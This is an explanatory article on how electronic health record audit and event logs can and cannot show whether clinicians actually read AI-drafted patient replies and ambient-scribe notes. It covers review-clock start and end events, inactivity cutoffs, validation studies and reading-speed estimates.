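# Review time and keystroke records as evidence that clinicians read AI drafts

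## What health record systems log when a clinician reviews an AI draft

Hospitals and clinics keep patient information in electronic health record systems. Since about 2023, many clinicians have also used these systems to read AI drafts, which are texts a language model writes for them, such as a reply to a patient's message or a visit note. A clinician has to review each draft before it reaches the patient or enters the record under the clinician's name. This review is important for catching errors. *For the record*, a survey of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition.

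Health record systems log when a user opens a document, types in it and signs it, but they can't record reading itself. From those time stamps, an analyst can calculate the review time, which is the logged time between a stated start event and a stated end event in the review of one draft. How much a review time proves about reading depends first on what the logs contain.

### Two kinds of draft, from writing to signature

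*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how replies are drafted at a Dutch university hospital that uses the health record system of Epic, an American vendor. When a patient writes to the clinic through an online portal, the software sorts the message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork). GPT-4 then writes a reply using the message, a standing instruction for that category, and chart details such as age, allergies and current medication. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank page. The system requires a review step before the draft can be sent. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies this way and started from the draft in 58% of them.

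The compulsory step guarantees that the draft appears on a screen before it goes out. It can't guarantee more than that.

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how a microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so a sentence that the microphone missed never reaches the note. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft, and is responsible for what the signed note contains. In one simulated test of five products that Kuhn cites, omissions made up roughly three-quarters of all errors. Reviewers are also most likely to miss omissions, because nothing in the draft shows that a fact is missing.

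When a clinician checks a drafted reply about a drug dose or a test result, most of the facts are in the chart, and looking them up leaves log entries. The facts needed to check an AI scribe's note are mostly in the clinician's memory of a conversation that ended minutes or hours ago. The clinician can compare the note with that memory thoroughly without leaving a log entry.

### The audit log

The audit log is the time-stamped record of who viewed or changed what in a health record. Each row holds a user, a patient, an action and a time. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, a study of how health care workers share patients, prints some rows from an Epic system. The log words its actions tersely, for example "CHART REVIEW NOTES". Four rows, all from one worker on one morning in 2020, look like this with the actions in plain English:

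| Time | Worker | Patient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:27 | B | 2 | Loaded the template for the visit |
| 06:33:11 | B | 2 | Viewed a summary of the patient |
| 06:34:41 | B | 2 | Went to the notes in the chart |
| 06:36:27 | B | 2 | Went to a visit in the chart |

Worker B went to the notes at 06:34:41 and moved on 106 seconds later. The rows do not show whether B read one note closely, skimmed five, or talked to a nurse in between. According to *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022), a review of 102 studies, one of the basic decisions in any time measure is whether to count a three-minute gap as reading or as time away from the computer.

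Only a few audit log entries are useful for studying a drafted reply. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used three: the last view of the message, the start of the reply, and the sending. When clinicians kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording, the median time was 53 seconds from last view to start and 74 seconds from start to sending. When they began with a blank page, the median time from last view to start was 34 seconds. The extra 19 seconds may be time spent reading the draft, but the comparison does not show this clearly. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, those who began with a blank page also had the draft on the screen, and people may choose a blank page when they already know the answer.

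Audit log entries can be difficult to match to a clinician's actions. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, wanted to track what physicians did after opening an alert in their inbox, but the codes in the log were hard to interpret. They created simulated patients and had a physician open alerts and click through the charts. A data manager then searched the log for the entries those clicks had produced. Anyone timing the review of AI drafts would benefit from running the same test for each type of draft before relying on a log entry to mark the start or end of review.

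Hospitals have these logs because the Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires health care organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic patient data (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*). *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), from the US health department (HHS), lists their purposes as detecting improper access and intrusions, tracing unauthorised disclosures, and providing forensic evidence after a breach. The rule does not specify what a log must record, so the level of detail varies between systems.

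Every federally certified health record system must also keep at least one log that supports audits of record access, according to Rule and colleagues. The *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), listed the criteria on auditable events and audit reports for removal. However, the final rule of October 2026 kept every privacy and security requirement, as Gayed (2026) reported for investors in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*.

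The log's security purpose explains much of what it lacks. An employee who opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity commits an offence by opening it, whether or not they read any of it. HHS lists "reading" with creating, editing and deleting among the events that an application log normally captures, but here "reading" means that a program fetches a record and shows it.

### Other event logs, and the vendors' dashboards

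An event log is any machine record of user actions in the health record system, and the audit log is one kind. Rule and colleagues mention others that cover a single activity, such as handling inbox messages or inserting text templates into notes. Some contain detail that the audit log lacks. A separate record may show what a clinician typed and when.

Scribe products also keep their own logs. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) used editing data from inside the scribe software, covering 1,295 clinicians. In one comparison that *For the record* describes, most of the scribe products required the clinician to copy the note and paste it into the health record. A clinician who reviews the note in the scribe's window, then pastes and signs it, will appear in the hospital's audit log to have finished in seconds. The analyst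 also needs the scribe vendor's log to interpret that short time.

Epic and its competitors also process event logs into summary measures, usually per week or month, and show them to administrators on dashboards. Epic's dashboard is called Signal. The summaries save hospitals from handling raw logs, which can run to hundreds of gigabytes a year, but they don't show how the vendor calculated the measures. Rule and colleagues found that only eight of the 102 studies they reviewed reported any validation of the measures used, whether a vendor or the researchers had built them. They also found that the results of one large vendor validation, which compared logs with direct observation of 337 clinicians, had never been published. A more basic problem for studying the review of AI drafts is that weekly or monthly totals contain no data on individual drafts.

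### Opened, displayed, read, checked

People who cite logs as evidence of review tend to run together four different events.

| Event | What the clinician did | What the audit log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | Clicked on the draft, or on the message it answers | A row with user, patient, action and time |
| Displayed | Left the draft on the screen for some time | Usually only the gap before the next row |
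| Read | Took in the words | Nothing |
| Checked | Compared the words with the patient's facts | Nothing, apart from rows for any chart pages opened along the way |

The log records directly when a clinician opens a draft, but display time, or dwell time, has to be inferred from the gap between logged events. That estimate can be too long or too short. Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, give an example of each. The log overstates the time when a physician leaves a session open while seeing a patient, and understates it when a physician works with several windows at once.

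The time a note appeared before a user is easily mistaken for the time the user saw it. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that an audit log includes the time a note appeared, and in the next sentence treats this as a way to learn whether the clinician saw the note at once or hours later. Such logs can serve as evidence in a malpractice case, where the whole dispute could be about whether the clinician saw the note when it appeared.

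Amroze and colleagues tracked alerts that warned primary care physicians about the medication of older patients who had just left hospital. The intended physicians opened 616 alerts and went straight to the patient's record after 208 of them (33.8%). The others stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds before the physician moved to something else. That is long enough to read a brief alert, but the log can't show whether the physicians read them.

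The absence of a chart lookup is also weak evidence that a physician did not read an alert. Physicians looked at the record after 54.8% of the alerts that recommended a medication change but after only 28.1% of those that just gave information, as one would expect if they read the alerts and judged that many needed no action. When the researchers extended the window to the end of the following day and included alerts that a colleague had opened first, they found that the physician had acted on 330 more. An auditor who checked only the first five minutes would have counted those alerts as ignored.

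Engagement means reading the draft and comparing it with what is known about the patient, the two of the four events that the log does not record. Rubber-stamping means approving a draft without reading it, or without checking what was read. A clinician who reads every line of a scribe's note at normal speed, finds it fluent and signs it without thinking back to the visit has rubber-stamped it, even though the review time looks normal. A short review time can therefore, at best, help identify drafts that were not read, but not those that were read and left unchecked.

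### Why unchanged drafts draw attention to time

An edit to a draft, such as a corrected dose or an added sentence, shows that somebody worked on that passage, but not that they read the rest. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared each draft with the message sent, using standard word-overlap scores. Among replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording, a median of 86% of the draft's words also appeared in the final message. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most scribe notes before signing, and most heavily in the assessment and plan, where the diagnosis and next steps go, so a note with a reworked plan may still have a history section that nobody looked at.

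A draft sent word for word offers no such evidence, because the final text is identical whether the clinician studied the draft and found nothing wrong or clicked through without looking at it. An auditor who wants to tell these cases apart has to look outside the text. Time stamps are appealing mainly because the system already records them for every draft, at no extra cost and without a questionnaire. Relying on them also calls for caution, because a good drafting tool should produce more drafts that need no change, and so more cases in which time is the only evidence left.

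### Why time in notes cannot answer the question

The time measure hospitals most often have is time in notes, which covers all active time in note-writing screens, usually per day or per visit. The largest multi-site study of ambient scribes so far, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026), used a version of it. The researchers took monthly Signal data for 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom had received access to a scribe, and compared the change in adopters' times with the change among colleagues without a scribe. Adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), a fall of about 10%.

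It is tempting to read the 16 minutes as typing that clinicians no longer have to do. They might equally be checking that clinicians no longer do. Time in notes adds the two together:

change in time in notes = change in writing time + change in reviewing time

Total time would fall by 16 minutes if scribes cut writing by 46 minutes and reviewing drafts added 30, or if they cut writing by 20 minutes and reviewing added 4. These splits are invented, as the study has no data on the real one. Review time could even have fallen, since clinicians reread their own notes before scribes existed. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more, 27.3 minutes, but this does not show how long they spent reviewing, because heavier use means both less typing and more drafts that clinicians could sign unread.

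Time in notes leaves out some of the checking. According to *Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics*, Epic counts time spent composing notes separately from clinical review, which covers time spent on earlier notes and test results. If a clinician leaves a draft to look up a potassium value, Signal does not count the lookup as time in notes. Rotenstein and colleagues found that total time in the record fell by 13.4 minutes, less than documentation time did, and suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on tasks such as reviewing documentation for accuracy. They did not measure where the time went, and the confidence intervals of the two figures overlap. Signal's clock also stops after five seconds without input, so it can undercount silent reading.

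This measure doesn't cover drafted replies, because Signal counts that work as inbox time. For notes and replies alike, the figures are monthly averages. If a clinician signed one note in ten without reading it and read the rest with ordinary care, the average would hardly change. To find the unread notes, an analyst has to use the event logs to time each draft separately.

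## Choosing when the review clock starts, stops and pauses

To time the review of one draft, an analyst has to choose a start event, an end event and an inactivity cutoff, which is how long the clinician can be inactive before the clock stops. Two analysts who choose differently can get 95 seconds and 6 seconds for the same review from the same log.

The invented log below shows how that happens. A physician opens a patient's message with a drafted reply beside it, looks at both, starts from the draft, makes a small change and sends the reply.

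| Time (seconds) | Event | Gap since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opens the message and draft | |
| 4 | Scrolls | 4 |
| 22 | Scrolls | 18 |
| 31 | Clicks "Start with draft" | 9 |
| 33 | Presses a key | 2 |
| 41 | Presses a key | 8 |
| 95 | Sends the reply | 54 |

An audit log would probably hold only the rows for the opening, the click and the sending. Xia, Lew and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, describe audit logs as capturing click-based actions that display or modify patient data. The analyst needs a more detailed event log for scrolling and typing.

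### The start event

The broadest definition of review time starts the clock when the draft first appears on the clinician's screen and stops it when the reply is sent. For the invented log, this gives 95 seconds, which includes the time the physician spent on the patient's message, shown on the same screen, and any time spent looking away.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, tried to separate reading from writing in 10,679 replies by 122 primary care physicians at UC San Diego Health. They measured read time from the physician's most recent selection of the message to the click on "reply", "start with draft" or "start blank reply", and reply time from that click to the sending of the reply. By these definitions, the invented review has a read time of 31 seconds and a reply time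 of 64 seconds.

Fifty-two of the physicians had volunteered to try the drafts. The researchers picked 25 of them at random to start at once and had the other 27 wait three weeks. The remaining 70 physicians had not volunteered and never received drafts. The median read times, in seconds, were:

| Group | Three weeks before | Weeks 1 to 3 | Weeks 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts from week 1 | 26 | 31 | 31 |
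| Drafts from week 4 | 25 | 29 | 32 |
| No drafts | 21 | 22 | 23 |

Tai-Seale and colleagues estimated from a statistical model of all three groups that access to drafts raised read time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). The estimated change in reply time was −5.9%, with an interval from −16.6% to 6.2%, so it is unclear whether reply time changed. Replies became 17.9% longer.

The drafts may not explain all of the rise in read time. In the group that had to wait for drafts, the median rose from 25 to 29 seconds before anyone had seen one, and then only to 32 seconds once they arrived. The model adjusts for trends that all the physicians shared, but not for a trend confined to the volunteers, who knew they were in a trial.

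Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that the estimate reflects physicians having two texts to read, and perhaps checking the drafts for hallucinations (false statements made up by a language model). But even if the estimate is right, 21.8% of a 26-second median is about six seconds. Two of the drafts printed in the paper are 103 and 160 words long, and hardly anyone could read either in that time. The figure may be small partly because it averages over all replies by physicians with access, including those who ignored the draft.

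Reading done after the click counts as reply time. "Start with draft" puts the text where the physician can edit it, so a sensible physician might click at once and read it there. That physician could have a read time of 3 seconds and a reply time of 90 seconds, and an auditor who took "read time" literally would conclude that nobody had looked at the draft. The flat reply time is also ambiguous because, like time in notes, it combines reading and typing.

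Starting the clock at the most recent selection can also produce false flags, where the measure marks a properly reviewed draft as unread. Suppose a physician opens a message at noon, reads it and the draft for 40 seconds, and leaves to see a patient. At five o'clock the physician reopens the message, remembers it, and clicks "start with draft" after 3 seconds. The logged read time is 3 seconds. The Dutch study of drafted replies also started its clock at the last view.

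An analyst can avoid this by adding up all the time the clinician had the draft open. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* uses a similar method for whole visits. In its example, a clinician looks at a chart from 1:00 to 1:03 pm, sees the patient at 1:40, and finishes the documentation that evening or the next day. The researchers put all of one clinician's log entries for a visit in order, grouped them into active segments and summed the segments.

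The clock should also not start before the draft is available. At UC San Diego, a draft typically took just under a minute to appear after the patient's message arrived, and if none had come within four minutes, the physician saw the message alone. If a system shows the message first and adds the draft later, starting the clock too early would count time spent on the message as time available for the draft.

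A clock that starts with editing has the opposite fault. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied an ambient scribe in 14 emergency departments of Inova Health System in Virginia. Clinicians there wrote 315,242 notes between May 2024 and June 2025 and used the scribe for 8.6% of them. The researchers measured "editing time" from the first keystroke or cursor placement after the initial draft until the clinician signed, excluding idle time, defined as more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity.

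For the 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without the scribe, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 minutes for unassisted notes. The median difference within clinicians was 0.17 minutes (about ten seconds), with a confidence interval from one minute less to a minute and a half more. Clinicians also typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note.

For a conventional note, editing time excludes the phase in which the clinician first types or dictates the text. The study therefore compares revising a machine's draft with revising one's own, and editing time may not include much of the typing that the scribe saved. The results do not necessarily mean that clinicians typed less and spent the time they saved on checking.

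Editing time also leaves out any reading done before the first click or keystroke. A clinician who reads the whole draft, then clicks on one wrong word, corrects it and signs will have an editing time of a few seconds, while a colleague who clicks at the top of the note before reading it with the same care will have an editing time of several minutes. In the invented log, timing from the first keystroke to sending gives 62 seconds and omits the 33 seconds before it, when the physician most likely did the first reading.

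Kashiouris and colleagues also excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero seconds, grouping them with negative intervals as implausible values. For a note that a clinician typed, zero probably means bad data. For an AI draft, zero is what this clock should show when a clinician opens the draft and signs it unchanged, whether or not they read it. Someone auditing for rubber-stamping needs these notes, but the exclusion removes them before the analysis. This may do little harm in a study of workload, but the 19.2 minutes is not evidence that clinicians review AI drafts at length, because the figure leaves out the notes with the least editing.

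### The end event

The review clock for a reply to a patient can usually stop when the clinician sends it, because the log records the sending and nobody can revise the text afterwards. Choosing a stopping point is harder for notes, because a clinician can save one unsigned and return to it later.

*Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2020), a review of 85 studies, includes a short example log in which a user edits a section of a note at 13:04:35, saves the note unsigned at 13:04:37 and signs it at 13:04:42. The log covers only the seven seconds from the edit to the signature, and the user could have spent ten minutes on the note before then. An analyst who pulls only the last few entries before each signature will find many reviews that, like this one, look too short for anyone to have read the note.

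A clinician can also sign long after finishing with the text, or long before starting on it. At Inova, clinicians completed AI-assisted notes an average of 21 hours after the decision to admit or discharge the patient. Most of that time was surely waiting. The time from a draft's creation to its signature mainly reflects how clinicians organise their day.

Some analysts, including researchers in Freiburg, instead stop the clock at the last keystroke. This excludes the wait before signing, but also any final read-through. In the invented log, the physician pressed the last key at 41 seconds and sent the reply at 95. The physician may have spent those 54 seconds rereading the whole reply or talking with a nurse. A clock that ran from the first keystroke to the last would record a review of 8 seconds. Stopping at the last keystroke also cannot time the review of a draft that the clinician sent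 without typing.

The review clock needs a separate end event for drafts that the clinician rejects. A physician who reads a draft and clicks "start blank reply" has finished reviewing it at that click, and the time from then to sending is ordinary writing. Tai-Seale and colleagues' read time handles this case well because it ends at the click, whichever button the physician chose. A clock that ran from opening to sending would count writing the new reply as review of the discarded draft.

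Sending a reply can also generate text that looks like evidence of review. At UC San Diego, the software by default added a sentence stating that part of the message was generated automatically and "was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. Because the software adds this sentence, it provides no evidence of the physician's reading beyond what is in the log.

### The inactivity cutoff

Between start and end there will be silences, and the analyst has to decide how many of them to count. Suppose the gaps between successive events in a review last g₁, g₂ and so on, and the cutoff is c. Every gap up to c counts in full. For longer gaps, two rules are in use:

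credit rule: active time = the sum of min(gᵢ, c) over all gaps

drop rule: active time = the sum of only those gaps that are no longer than c

The credit rule counts each long gap as c seconds, on the assumption that the clinician was present for at least that long before leaving. The drop rule counts each long gap as zero, so the two totals differ by c times the number of long gaps. With a 5-second cutoff, four of the six gaps in the invented log are long. The credit rule gives 4 + 5 + 5 + 2 + 5 + 5 = 26 seconds, and the drop rule gives 4 + 2 = 6 seconds.

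| Cutoff | Long gaps credited | Long gaps dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 26 s | 6 s |
| 30 seconds | 71 s | 41 s |
| 45 seconds | 86 s | 41 s |
| 60 seconds | 95 s | 95 s |
| 5 minutes | 95 s | 95 s |

The most common cutoff is the five seconds used by Epic's Signal dashboard. Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues (2024), in *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, used it for 200,081 physicians at 396 organisations. Published descriptions don't make clear which rule Epic applies to longer gaps. According to *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*, the clock stops after five seconds without mouse movement, keystrokes or clicks, which sounds like the credit rule. The 2022 review by Rule and colleagues defines Epic's active use as periods with gaps of less than five seconds, which sounds like the drop rule.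 The choice of rule makes a fourfold difference for the invented review, though it may make only a moderate difference over a physician's whole day.

Epic's 5-second cutoff partly measures what people do with their hands while they read. A reader who moves the pointer down the page line by line keeps the clock running throughout, while one who reads without touching the mouse or keyboard stops it after five seconds, even though both may have read equally well.

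Cerner, another large American vendor, counts time as active if actions come less than 45 seconds apart, or if a minute contains more than 15 keystrokes, 3 mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement, according to Rule and colleagues. Researchers who work from raw logs have used cutoffs of 30 seconds, 45 seconds, 1 minute, 90 seconds and 5 minutes. Others divide the day into blocks of one or five minutes and count any block that contains an action. With this method, the invented review would count as 120 seconds using one-minute blocks or 300 seconds using a five-minute block, both longer than the review itself.

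Studies are difficult to compare because they use so many definitions. Of the 58 studies in the 2022 review that measured active time, only 34 explained their definition or cited an article that did. In *Time to unleash power of tools to audit physicians’ EHR burden*, written for the American Medical Association, Henry describes a comparison of two vendors' measures. One vendor's clock stopped after five seconds, while the other's method was proprietary. The researchers who compared them asked vendors to standardise their time-out intervals.

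Xia and colleagues summed the intervals between successive actions in raw audit logs, excluding any interval over five minutes. Their log held more than 80 million actions over 50,027 clinician-days, or roughly 1,600 a day. The median counted time was 307 minutes a day, which works out to about one action every 11 or 12 seconds. A 5-second cutoff would make little sense for such a log, because the average gap between actions is more than twice that long even within counted time.

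The same thing happens in the invented review if the log records only the opening, the click and the sending. The gaps are then 31 and 64 seconds, so a 5-second cutoff gives 10 seconds under the credit rule and none under the drop rule. The 60-second cutoff, which gave the full 95 seconds with the fuller log, now gives 91 under the credit rule and 31 under the drop rule. A cutoff that works well with mouse and keyboard data can fail badly with audit log rows, so a report that gives the cutoff should also say which events reset the clock.

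A five-minute cutoff has a different weakness when used to time the review of a single draft. A physician who opens a draft, takes a phone call for four minutes and 50 seconds and then signs will appear to have reviewed the draft for nearly five minutes. If the call had lasted 20 seconds longer, the drop rule would have removed the whole gap and left a review time of a few seconds. These errors tend to average out over a day of 1,600 actions, but not in a single review.

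Clinicians spend some pauses on other tasks, such as looking something up elsewhere in the chart. Rule and colleagues note that vendors' inbox measures count only time on the inbox screens, while some researchers count all the time between opening a message and answering it. For the review of a draft, it makes sense to count lookups in the same patient's chart but not work on other patients.

Even hourly totals are too coarse to show how long a clinician spent on a single draft, whatever the cutoff. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* uses times from an Epic log that applies the 5-second cutoff and then totals each activity by the hour.

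The choice of cutoff depends on the analyst's claim. To argue that a review was too short for anyone to have read the draft, the analyst should add up every opening of the draft and apply no cutoff. This total is the most time the clinician can have spent on the draft inside the system, and only block counts that overstate the time could exceed it. If the review looks short only after a 5-second cutoff, the clinician may have been reading without touching the mouse. A cutoff is more useful for long reviews, where it can remove some of the time the draft was open with nobody at the computer. Somebody was probably at the computer during the remaining time, but that doesn't show that they read the draft.

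### How well logged times match observation

Researchers can test a clock by watching people work and comparing the observed times with the logged ones, but they seldom do. Of the 85 studies that Rule, Chiang and Hribar reviewed, 19 (22%) validated their results, nine of them by direct observation. The 2022 review covered 102 studies, of which eight were validated. Three of these compared duty hours with other records of when residents had worked, two checked which clinicians had dealt with which patients, two compared time in the record with clinicians' own reports, and one compared login times with screen recordings. None set out to check the time spent on a single note or message.

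Among studies that reported accuracy, errors were largest for short tasks. For time in the record per patient visit, Rule, Chiang and Hribar found errors ranging from 43% too high (4.3 minutes in the log against 3.0 observed) to 33% too low. For the length of whole appointments, the errors in three studies were 4%, 14% and 29%.

Four studies in that review tried different settings, such as treating a gap as idle after 10 minutes instead of 5, and none reported a significant change in its results. This suggests that the choice of setting matters little for measures that run to hours, but the finding does not extend to reviews of a minute or two. In the invented example, raising the cutoff from 5 to 60 seconds increased the measured review time from 26 seconds to 95.

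*Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) used unusually good material for a comparison, recordings of clinicians' screens that a children's hospital at Stanford kept for 14 days for technical support. A researcher watched the recordings of 31 intensive care clinicians over 91 clinician-days and noted when each person logged in, became inactive and logged out. A colleague did the same for a fifth of the recordings, and the two agreed closely.

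The time between login and logout in the log matched the video very well, with medians of 61 and 63 minutes a day and a correlation of 0.98. Logging in and out are definite events, so the match mainly shows that the system records them properly.

The log undercounted active time. The researchers applied a one-minute cutoff and credited one minute to each longer gap, which gave a median of 10 active minutes a day, compared with 47 on the recordings. The correlation was still 0.72, which Sinha and colleagues call strong. But a correlation shows only that clinicians with more logged time also tended to have more observed time, so it can be high even when the log misses most of the minutes. Here each minute of logged active time corresponded to 1.9 minutes on the recordings.

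Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings may also have inflated active time. They counted a clinician as inactive only if the screen locked, which took between 5 and 15 minutes without activity, depending on the workstation. Someone who walked away for four minutes counted as active the whole time. The true figure therefore probably lies between 10 and 47 minutes. For anyone timing drafts, the width of that range is the main result. Both ends describe the same people on the same days, and much of the difference comes from how a pause is defined.

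Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision*, used software instead of a person to analyze the recordings. They developed it on 111 minutes of simulated work and tested it on 86 minutes of real sessions. It correctly identified the task on the screen 94% of the time, and it separated activity from inactivity by comparing video frames. Its estimates of active time were closer to clinicians' own annotations for reviewing results, where the screen changes visibly, than for note entry, where the changes are subtle. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that cutoffs should depend on the task. Comparing frames is unlikely to detect silent reading, though, because a still page looks the same whether or not someone is reading it.

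Averages from different hospitals sometimes agree well. Rotenstein and Molina (2024), in *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, cite a log-based study in which emergency physicians spent a median of 6.8 minutes per patient in the record. Observers elsewhere had measured 6.5 minutes. Because the physicians and departments differed, the match may be partly luck.

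Clinicians at Inova spent about 19 minutes editing one note, nearly three times as long as the other emergency physicians, in the log-based study, spent on all their work in the record for one patient. The 60-second cutoff may explain part of the difference, because it counts interruptions of up to a minute as editing time, and emergency departments have many interruptions. Staffing may also contribute, since some physicians in the log-based study were supervising residents and might only have had to attest a note that someone else had written. The two studies don't show how much each factor contributes, and neither figure should be treated as a normal review time.

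A hospital that cannot observe clinicians or record their screens can test its review clock with scripted sessions. *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* describes such a test at a mental health hospital in Toronto. Staff wrote ten test runs based on physicians' usual work. A research assistant carried them out in a test copy of the record system, with deliberate pauses, while a spreadsheet and a screen recorder recorded the actual times. The vendor then supplied the logged times for the same sessions.

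The two sets of times differed by 9% to 60%. Total time in the record and time on orders were within 20%, but documentation and chart review were off by 57% to 60% on one of the three days. Relative errors could be very large for tasks that took less than 30 seconds per patient. The system also sometimes assigned time to the wrong activity, because the form the assistant was filling in sat inside a larger page. The percentages are rough because they come from only one user over three days. The potential for large errors on short tasks is still relevant to drafted replies, since median read times at UC San Diego were 21 to 32 seconds.

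The same method would suit AI drafts. A tester could open a draft for a mock patient, read it for a measured 40 seconds without touching the mouse, and sign it unchanged. Further runs could add scrolling, a chart lookup, an interruption and a second opening an hour later. If the clock records zero for the first run, it cannot show that a real clinician failed to read a draft, and the hospital would know this before using it on anyone.

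### Reading that the log does not capture

All these clocks depend on the clinician reading the draft in a place that the log covers. Several common habits break that assumption.

Many inboxes have a preview pane that shows a message's text beside the list, so in some setups a clinician may be able to read a short draft before any event that the analyst counts as opening it. Emergency departments have track boards, screens that list all current patients with their results and progress. Rotenstein and Molina explain that analysts cannot estimate time on the track board from the activity log, although earlier research ranked the board as the second largest use of the record over a shift. The log therefore doesn't show when an emergency physician checks a draft against the results on the board.

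Phones are probably a bigger gap for scribe notes. Clinicians at Inova could use the scribe through a mobile app or on a desktop computer. Someone who reads the draft on a phone and then signs it at a desk may have a desktop review time of a few seconds. Sinha and colleagues did not validate times from Epic's own phone and tablet apps, and warn that their totals may be too low as a result. An analyst should check whether the extract includes mobile use and, if so, whether it is recorded under the same user and draft.

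A second screen has the same effect as several open windows, because a clinician can read the draft on one monitor while every click goes to the chart on the other. Sinha and colleagues also found that when a clinician logged in at a second workstation, the system ended the recorded session at the first, even if the clinician was still using the information shown there.

Rule, Chiang and Hribar note that audit logs do not track phone calls, pagers, face-to-face conversations or paper, so the logs miss some of the checking that clinicians do. A physician who calls the pharmacy about a dose in a drafted reply has checked it better than most, but the log shows only a gap in activity, which a cutoff may then remove from the review time. Rule and colleagues also note that some logs show who opened a patient's record but not which note or result the person viewed, so even a recorded opening may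 not refer to the draft.

Nearly all of these gaps make a review look shorter than it was. In the 2022 literature review, 17 articles warned that log measures may underestimate time in the record, such as when people read without clicking, and six warned that they may overestimate it. When a review appears to last only a few seconds, anyone interpreting the logs should check whether the clinician had the draft open earlier, on another device or in another program before concluding that nobody read it.

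## Estimating how long a draft takes to read

Whether a 20-second review is short depends on the draft. It is plenty of time for a two-line reply about a refill, but hardly enough for the opening paragraphs of a long visit note. To compare reviews of different drafts, analysts estimate the expected reading time, which is the number of words a reviewer has to read divided by an assumed reading speed. It makes sense to add a fixed time for opening the draft and finding one's place on the screen:

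expected reading time in seconds = (60 × words to read ÷ reading speed in words per minute) + fixed time

With a speed of 238 words per minute and a fixed time of 4 seconds, a 200-word draft should take about 54 seconds.

Which words to count depends on what the review time covers. If timing starts when a patient's message and the drafted reply appear together, the analyst should count the words in both. A clinician who read the message earlier in the day may need to read only the draft. The analyst can leave out the sign-off and any automatic sentence about AI, because nobody needs to reread them each time.

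The 4 seconds of fixed time is an invented figure. A hospital can measure its own by having staff open and approve test drafts of only a few words. The fixed time hardly matters for a long note, but it makes up almost half of the total for a 20-word reply, which takes only 5 seconds to read.

### Reading speed

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants, provides the best general figure. It found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most reading between 175 and 300. A 160-word draft would take an average reader about 40 seconds, and most readers between 32 and 55 seconds.

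Many textbooks and articles give 300 words per minute instead. Brysbaert traces that number partly to short tests on very easy texts and partly to a much-cited table of data from ten skilled readers, who were probably students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An auditor who assumes 300 instead of 238 will expect every draft to take about a fifth less time to read.

The participants in the meta-analysis were mostly university students, reading in their first language for comprehension or pleasure. Clinicians have a similar level of education, but some are older or read drafts in a second language. In one study that Brysbaert describes, Dutch speakers with reasonably good English read a novel 17% more slowly in English than in Dutch. Reading also tends to slow down after about age 60.

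People read more slowly when nobody is watching them. In another study from the review, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter in a laboratory and 69 minutes at home. Both groups did equally well on a quiz, though the comparison is imperfect because the home group took it later. A clinician in a busy clinic may likewise take twice the expected time without reading more carefully.

Longer words take longer to read. For English, Brysbaert suggests this correction:

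reading speed = 238 × 4.6 ÷ average word length in letters

Words in non-fiction average 4.6 letters. For a text whose words average 5.4 letters, correcting for word length gives an expected reading speed of 203 words per minute, and participants in a study that used such texts read at 182. The correction suits a note written in full sentences. It is doubtful for a list of blood pressures and abbreviations, where the words are short but each one carries a fact.

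People differ widely and consistently in how fast they read. When researchers gave people two texts of 7,300 words each, speeds on the two correlated at 0.95. In the 1970s, two psychologists identified six students who read more than 450 words per minute and understood as much as six others who read 200 to 300. An unusually fast reader could therefore read a whole draft at twice the average speed, which is one reason to compare clinicians with their own usual speed.

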